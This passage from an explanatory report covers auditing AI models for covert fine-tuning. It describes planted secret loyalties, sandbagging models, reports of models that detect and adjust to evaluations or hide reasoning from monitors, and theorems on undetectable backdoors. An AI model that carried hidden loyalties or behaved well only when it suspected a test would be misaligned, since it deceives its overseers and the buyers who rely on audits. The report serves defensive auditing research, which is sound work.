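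The real limit may be higher because the 30 replies came from only ten prompts. If a model tends to answer the same prompt the same way, the test amounts to little more than ten trials, for which the limit is 26%.

More trials of the same kind would not solve the problem. At the first three levels of knowledge, the auditors collected 450 replies from each model and detected nothing, which by the same formula puts the rate below 0.7%, but only for prompts like the ones they used. These models misbehaved in 70% of the conversations that met their condition.

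Drawing prompts at random from real use avoids this mismatch, but the sample may miss rare conditions. If one prompt in a million meets the condition, 100,000 random prompts have about a 90% chance of containing none that do. Since the loyalty activates only 70% of the time when the condition is met, the chance of seeing no misbehavior is 93%. The auditor would need about 4.3 million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A product that handles ten million requests a day would meet the condition about ten times daily.

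Testing for loyalty to specific suspects is more efficient than random sampling if the list of suspects is short. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every combination of possible beneficiary and condition. With 500 beneficiaries, 20 conditions and 20 conversations per combination, this takes 200,000 conversations, and they consider such a search impractical for even a moderately broad list. The law firm that bought the contract-reviewing agent could start with ten names, such as the vendor's owners, investors and largest clients, which would take 4,000 conversations. It could give the agent pairs of contracts that differ only in a company's name and check whether the advice changes. If it doesn't, that would be good evidence against loyalty to those ten under the conditions tested, but not against loyalty to anyone else.

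### Screening the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data than with the models. They diluted the planted conversations with ordinary ones and trained three more 7-billion-weight models on the mixtures. Without telling Claude Haiku 4.5 about the loyalty, they asked it to rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, in a random sample of 100 from each mixture.

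| Planted share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, planted | Loyalty activates in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) | 61.5% of the right conversations |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) | 64.5% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) | 55.5% |

Dilution barely weakened the models' loyalty to a politician, because each model still trained on about 48,000 planted examples, counting repeats. It also made the models harder to expose. Even auditors who knew which politician to ask about got a model to admit its loyalty in at most one reply out of 30.

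Precision fell because there were fewer planted conversations to catch, not because Haiku got worse at recognizing them. In every sample, it wrongly gave the top rating to two ordinary conversations, or about 2% of them, and caught roughly 40% of the planted ones that a sample of that size should contain. These counts are tiny, but they allow a rough estimate for smaller shares. If ten of the vendor's 10,000 contracts were planted, a screen with the same error rates would flag about four of them along with 200 clean ones. Only 2% of the flags would be right, but a lawyer could read 204 contracts in a few weeks.

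That estimate is probably too optimistic for contracts. The planted conversations encouraged political violence, which is much easier to recognize than a slightly unfair clause. Lamerton and Roger also acknowledge that an attacker could train on data that looks harmless, as in the experiments on subliminal learning.

Screening also covers only the data that the trainer hands over, so it is strongest in combination with replay or a proof of training.

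### Models that suspect a test

Behavioral tests assume that a model acts the same way under test as in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of episodes whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The institute also found that models sometimes change their behavior when someone is monitoring them. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

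A passed audit could be nearly worthless if tampered agents can recognize tests. Suppose an audit consisting of one long scenario would catch 70% of tampered agents that believed it was real use, but tampered agents behave well whenever they suspect a test. If they suspect one 96% of the time, the audit catches only about 3% of them, and a pass lowers the estimated probability that an agent was tampered with from 5% to 4.9%.

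That is close to the worst case, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may decide it isn't, or may act no differently. Repetition also helps if the model's suspicion varies from one scenario to the next. With 75 separate scenarios, there is about a 95% chance that the agent will believe at least one is real. But repetition helps little if all the scenarios share something that gives the test away, such as an implausible company or an unusually tidy set of files.

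A trainer can also build this caution into a hidden behavior. Lamerton and Roger gave Petri a description of the conditions that activate their model's hidden loyalty, which include evidence that the situation is real and not a researcher's probe. An obvious test would then fail to activate the loyalty even if it named the right politician and the user sounded extreme enough.

An auditor can check the model's written reasoning for suspicion that it is being tested and discard the affected tests, but this is becoming less reliable. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve, without writing down any steps, math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the figure was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at omitting specific content from their reasoning when told to. A model with these abilities might recognize a test without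 revealing it in writing.

Tests that closely resemble real use should help most. The law firm could insert test contracts into its ordinary workload, with the same formatting, file names and tools as the rest. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists awareness of testing as one of three main limits of examining only a model's final version, and recommends placing outside evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees. The evaluators could then test earlier checkpoints and see how the company uses its models internally. Awareness of testing doesn't affect hashes and replay, which check whether the model's weights match a record.

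### How realistic planted cases are

The success rates in these studies come from models that researchers altered on purpose, and real hidden training may be easier or harder to find.

Detecting covert fine-tuning in practice would probably be harder than in these games, where auditors usually know that there is something to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models were narrowly fine-tuned, which tends to leave clear traces, and that a tendency acquired more gradually could be more diffuse. In a May 2026 post, Jordan Taylor, first author of the sandbagging study, wrote that auditors can usually find a planted goal if the model is aware of it, but that isolated backdoors, which the model is not aware of, are usually much harder to catch. This matters for detecting covert fine-tuning because an attacker who wants one hidden security flaw doesn't need the model to know about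 it.

The best reason to expect an easier search is that training a model on one narrow behavior often changes others. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* cites models that endorsed violence and the enslavement of humans after researchers fine-tuned them only on insecure code. Training a model to have a narrow loyalty might similarly make it misbehave in many other situations, where ordinary tests would detect the misbehavior.

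Lamerton and Roger's results partly support this. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model without examples of the assistant refusing, it misbehaved in 22% of conversations that didn't meet the condition and in 19% of those about other politicians, mostly ones who resembled the intended beneficiary. Adding the refusals cut these rates to 1.5% and 0%. An attacker who includes refusals can therefore remove most of the spillover, at least in a model of this size, but spillover might still expose an attacker who leaves them out.

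Taylor and colleagues also raise the concern that their sandbaggers may have been harder to detect than ones that arise by accident. The red team trained the poor performance in directly, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing, where an auditor might have seen it. This matters a great deal for predicting whether future AI systems will hide their abilities of their own accord, but much less for covert fine-tuning, in which someone does train a behavior in directly. Taylor and colleagues say their setup represents a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators.

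Some methods also work on behaviors that nobody is known to have planted. Google's open model Gemma 3 27B expresses apparent distress after several rounds of conversation, so single-question tests miss it. Kane and colleagues found that fine-tuning a limited number of parameters brought out this distress much more readily in Gemma than in two other models that lack the tendency. They suggest that companies that already let customers fine-tune models through an API could let auditors run the same test without needing the weights. This access would be a substantial improvement on only questioning the model.

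The attackers in these studies were probably weaker than a determined real attacker in at least one respect. Petri and AuditBench's investigating agent are public, so a dishonest trainer can run them privately and keep adjusting a model until it passes. Auditors should keep some scenarios secret and give less weight to a pass on any test the trainer could have rehearsed.

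## What mathematics says about undetectable changes

Several theorems limit how much better tests could help auditors catch a trainer who rehearses. They show that, for certain kinds of network, no practical test, or no test at all, can reliably tell a tampered model from an honestly trained one, even if the tester can read every weight. The theorems' conditions depend largely on whether the tampering entered the model through the training data, the random numbers used in training, or direct changes to the weights.

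### Two kinds of undetectability

Suppose a referee tosses a coin to decide whether to give a tester a model from an honest training process or one from a tampered process. The tester knows how both processes work but doesn't know the trainer's secrets, and has to guess which process produced the model. If the tester is right with probability P, the tester's advantage is 2P − 1. Blind guessing gives an advantage of 0, and being right 75% of the time gives 0.5.

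Tampering is computationally undetectable if no efficient test can do more than a tiny bit better than guessing at telling a tampered model from a clean one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Trying every possible trigger might work, but it takes too long to count as efficient. Proofs of undetectability always assume that some mathematical problem is hard to solve, as most encryption does, and the guarantee fails if someone finds a fast solution.

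Tampering is statistically undetectable if no test works reliably, however much computing power the tester has. To prove this, mathematicians calculate the total variation distance between the two processes, which measures how differently they distribute their results. Suppose each process can produce only three models:

| Model | Honest process | Tampered process | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
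| A | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| B | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| C | 20% | 25% | 5 points |

The distance is half the sum of the differences, here 5 points, or 0.05. It equals the largest advantage any tester can have. The best strategy is to guess "tampered" for model C and "honest" for the others, which is right 52.5% of the time.

The distance also limits how far a test's catch rate can exceed its false-alarm rate. At a distance of 0.05, a test that wrongly flags 1% of honest models can catch at most 6% of tampered ones. If a buyer initially puts the chance of tampering at 5%, a pass lowers that estimate only to about 4.8%.

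Both definitions concern a tester who has no trusted copy of the model for comparison. A verifier who holds a hash of the certified weights can detect any later change to them, even one that such a tester would miss.

### The 2022 theorems

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues gave the first formal definitions of undetectable backdoors. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly plants a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount requested. The bank would not find the backdoor by checking the model's accuracy on past applications.

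If the bank can only query the model, the company can hide a backdoor in any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). Without the company's secret key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the tampered model and the original differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This severely limits behavioral testing, since choosing better questions would not help. A bank that can read the weights might notice the hidden mechanism, which is not disguised in the proof's construction, but it still couldn't find an input that triggers it.

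Goldwasser and colleagues also considered a bank that sees the architecture, the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. They proved that no efficient test can detect the tampering, assuming certain well-studied problems in cryptography and graph theory are hard.

This stronger result applies only to simple networks with a single hidden layer between the input and the output. The hidden layer consists of fixed random numbers, and training adjusts only the output layer. Modern training adjusts every layer many times, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether this kind of backdoor could survive that. They proved that a trainer can rewrite any network so that further training doesn't change it, which would protect a backdoor from a customer's fine-tuning. But the customer would probably notice that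 the fine-tuning had no effect.

### Deep networks with a random first layer

In July, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a result for networks with many layers. It holds against testers with unlimited computing power who can see all the weights. The network has to meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a table of random numbers, drawn from a bell curve, that compresses the input into far fewer values. Training never changes this table.
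- The later layers roughly preserve distances. Similar values can't produce very different outputs, and clearly different values can't produce nearly identical ones.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as the brightness levels of pixels.

This backdoor lets the trainer turn any input into a different one that the model treats as almost the same. For example, a system meant to detect changes to an image could miss one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the trainer's secret can efficiently find even one pair of inputs that the model confuses as badly. Unlike a secret loyalty, the backdoor doesn't make the model act on someone's behalf.

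Honest networks of this kind also contain such pairs, but nobody knows what they are. A dishonest trainer differs from an honest one mainly in knowing a secret, so even a perfect inspection of the weights may find nothing.

If the first layer compresses *n* input values into *m*, the total variation distance between honest and tampered models is about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. The distance shrinks with stronger compression but never reaches zero. Bogdanov and colleagues give a simple test that achieves an advantage of this order. The test sums the squares of the first layer's weights, and tampering makes this sum slightly smaller on average.

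With 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, the total averages 1,000,000 for honest models and typically varies by about 1,400 from one model to the next. Tampering lowers the average by only about 100, so the test would be right about 51.4% of the time. Other tests can improve on its advantage over guessing by at most a constant times a logarithmic factor.

Bogdanov and colleagues also built a small example network using Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. The network's first layer compresses 784 pixel values into 256. A classifier that used the network's output was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for linear models, so a network can meet the three conditions and still be useful. The backdoor also worked, but √(256/784) is 0.57, so the theorem gives little assurance that the tampering would be hard to detect in a network this small.

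In separate tests on single layers, the planted secret was roughly a billion times stronger than anything standard search algorithms found. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the tampering becomes statistically detectable at this strength. They think it may still be computationally undetectable, but they haven't proved it.

### Would public randomness help?

In Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem, tampered training differs from honest training only in how the trainer draws the first layer. If the contract vendor's agent were a network of this kind, the vendor could tamper with it and still hand over a true and complete list of its 10,000 contracts. An exact replay from the recorded starting weights would reproduce the final weights, and a zero-knowledge proof of every update would be valid. A statistical check that the starting weights look random, like the one in proof-of-learning, would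 not reliably expose the tampering either, because the theorem covers every such check.

The obvious remedy is to stop the trainer from choosing the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested three ways to do this in 2022. The verifier could supply the numbers, the trainer could prove that it sampled them correctly, or several servers could generate them jointly, if at least one server is honest. A seed computed from the training data, as in Choi and colleagues' protocol, might also work.

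It is reasonable to infer that public randomness would stop the backdoor of July 2026, although none of these papers proves it. The theorem and its assumptions imply that someone given an honestly drawn first layer can't efficiently find inputs that it confuses so badly. A trainer who must accept a layer from a public formula is in that position. Trying a million seeds shouldn't help, since the trainer would face the same hard problem with each one.

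This works only if the formula that turns the seed into weights is standard, because a trainer who designs the formula could hide a weakness in it. The seed also has to determine every random choice in training, including the order of the data and, in reinforcement learning, the model's sampled attempts. Even then, a trainer who can choose among seeds could train several models honestly and release the one whose quirks they prefer. Generating the random numbers jointly with the auditor would prevent this.

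Cursor could use public randomness for its own training of Composer 2, but that would not show how Moonshot chose the starting weights of Kimi K2.5.

### Backdoors planted through data

Poisoned data gives an attacker less power than control over the random numbers does. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies the trigger rule, the condition an input must meet to set off a backdoor. The rule may be as simple as the presence of one word. A more complex rule can accept endless different inputs, so blocking the triggers already seen would not stop the attacker.

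The attacker wants a rule that nobody else can work out, just as nobody can forge a digital signature without the secret key. Kaneko proved that such secrecy is impossible if the rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, meaning the attacker's choice of which examples to pair with the bad behavior. A defender with full access to the model and as many labeled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule about as accurately as the attacker installed it.

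The proof is short:

1. The attacker labels some examples according to the rule and trains a model on them.
2. If the backdoor works, the model misbehaves on new inputs that fit the rule and behaves normally on others. The training procedure has therefore learned the rule from the examples.
3. A defender with a similar set of labeled examples can run the same procedure and get a model that recognizes triggers equally well.

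If the attacker's procedure produces a model that misses 10% of triggers and misfires on 2% of other inputs, the defender can expect the same error rates. If no efficient procedure can learn a rule, the attacker can't install it through labels. A secret key doesn't change this, because it either appears in the input, where the defender can read it, or reaches the weights only through the labels.

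Kaneko tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, four open language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. One experiment used lists of 16 numbers and two kinds of secret rule. The easy rule depended on the number in a single position, and the hard rule combined all 16 in a way that standard training struggles to learn. The table gives the range across the four models after training with 10,000 triggers; guessing would give 50%.

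| Rule | Attacker's model, training examples | Attacker's model, new examples | Defender's model, new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's model memorized many of its training examples but learned nothing that worked on new ones. The defender also failed, but there was no working backdoor to reconstruct.

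In another experiment, the trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the text. Kaneko tried six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, each about three times the one before. The defender typically needed the same size as the attacker or the next size up. Kaneko then repeated the experiment without giving the defender correct labels. Instead, the defender used an existing search tool to propose likely triggers and labeled them by whether the model misbehaved. This worked almost as well for up to eight strings but failed in most runs with ten. Defenders also did about as well as attackers on three published attacks whose triggers were sentence structure, writing style and word statistics.

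These results are good evidence for the theorem, but they offer limited help to a buyer who only suspects a backdoor. Kaneko acknowledges that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different task from detecting that one exists. The defender needs examples already labeled as triggers or non-triggers. Half of all possible inputs were triggers in the experiment with number lists, but in real use triggers may be far too rare to collect by chance.

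The proof also gives the defender a second model that recognizes triggers, not a readable description of the rule. A defender who knows what the misbehavior looks like could learn much the same by running the suspect model on the input. The result mainly shows that no cryptographic barrier prevents a defender who has examples from learning to recognize triggers.

It doesn't apply if the attacker also designs the training texts around a secret. A malicious supplier of contracts might try this, although Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic protection this way.

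### Which channels the theorems cover

Someone who can write to the weights directly has more freedom than someone who can only poison the data. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues proved in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) that such a person can plant backdoors that are computationally undetectable even to a tester who sees all the weights. Their proof assumes that honest developers also obfuscate their models, which means scrambling them cryptographically so that nobody can understand how they work. They call their constructions "purely theoretical".

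*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) gives a result for ordinary image classifiers, but it compares tampered models to clean copies with added random noise, not to untouched originals.

A defender might only try to recognize a trigger when it arrives, without judging the whole model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a game in which the attacker chooses the tampered function directly, but the backdoor must work for a trigger picked at random. The defender sees the function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. An efficient defense exists whenever the functions available to the attacker can be learned efficiently from examples. Under cryptographic assumptions, none exists if the attacker can use any program of moderate size. Kaneko's result fits with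 this, because an attacker limited to labels can install only rules that can be learned efficiently.

| Theorem | How the tampering gets in | What the defender has | What it proves | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, queries only | Direct change to the model | Answers to queries | Computationally undetectable | Any classifier |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, full view | Random numbers | Weights and training data | Computationally undetectable | One hidden layer with fixed random features |
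| Kalavasis and colleagues | Direct change to the model | Weights | Computationally undetectable | Obfuscated networks, including language models |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Direct change to the weights | Weights | Computationally undetectable among noisy copies | Image classifiers |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Random numbers | Weights | Statistically undetectable | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer |
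| Christiano and colleagues | Direct choice of the function | The function and one input | No efficient way to recognize triggers | Programs of moderate size |
| Kaneko | Labels of poisoned data | Weights and labeled examples | The defender can reconstruct the trigger rule | Any model, including language models |

Only Kaneko's theorem applies directly to language models as companies normally train them. Text meets the July 2026 result's condition on inputs, but the result also requires a first layer of fixed random weights and later layers that preserve distances. Language models usually begin with a table of trained weights, and nothing forces their later layers to preserve distances. The distance condition is so strict that Bogdanov and colleagues avoided building an ordinary ten-category classifier, because its last layer would probably have violated it.

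The practical scanners described earlier mostly searched for backdoors that came from ordinary training on poisoned data, so their success doesn't contradict the undetectability theorems and is only weak evidence about an attacker who writes to the weights directly. Kaneko cites a 2024 method by Draguns and colleagues that does this in transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Its designers claim that a defender can't trigger the backdoor even with full access to the weights. That would defeat a search for the trigger, but someone might still notice the change.

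*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it, using only queries to the suspect model. The method depends on the structure of the task, which the attacker can't change. According to a summary by Christiano and colleagues, the results cover tasks whose correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or have a similarly simple mathematical structure. Nobody has shown that writing code or reviewing contracts has such a structure.
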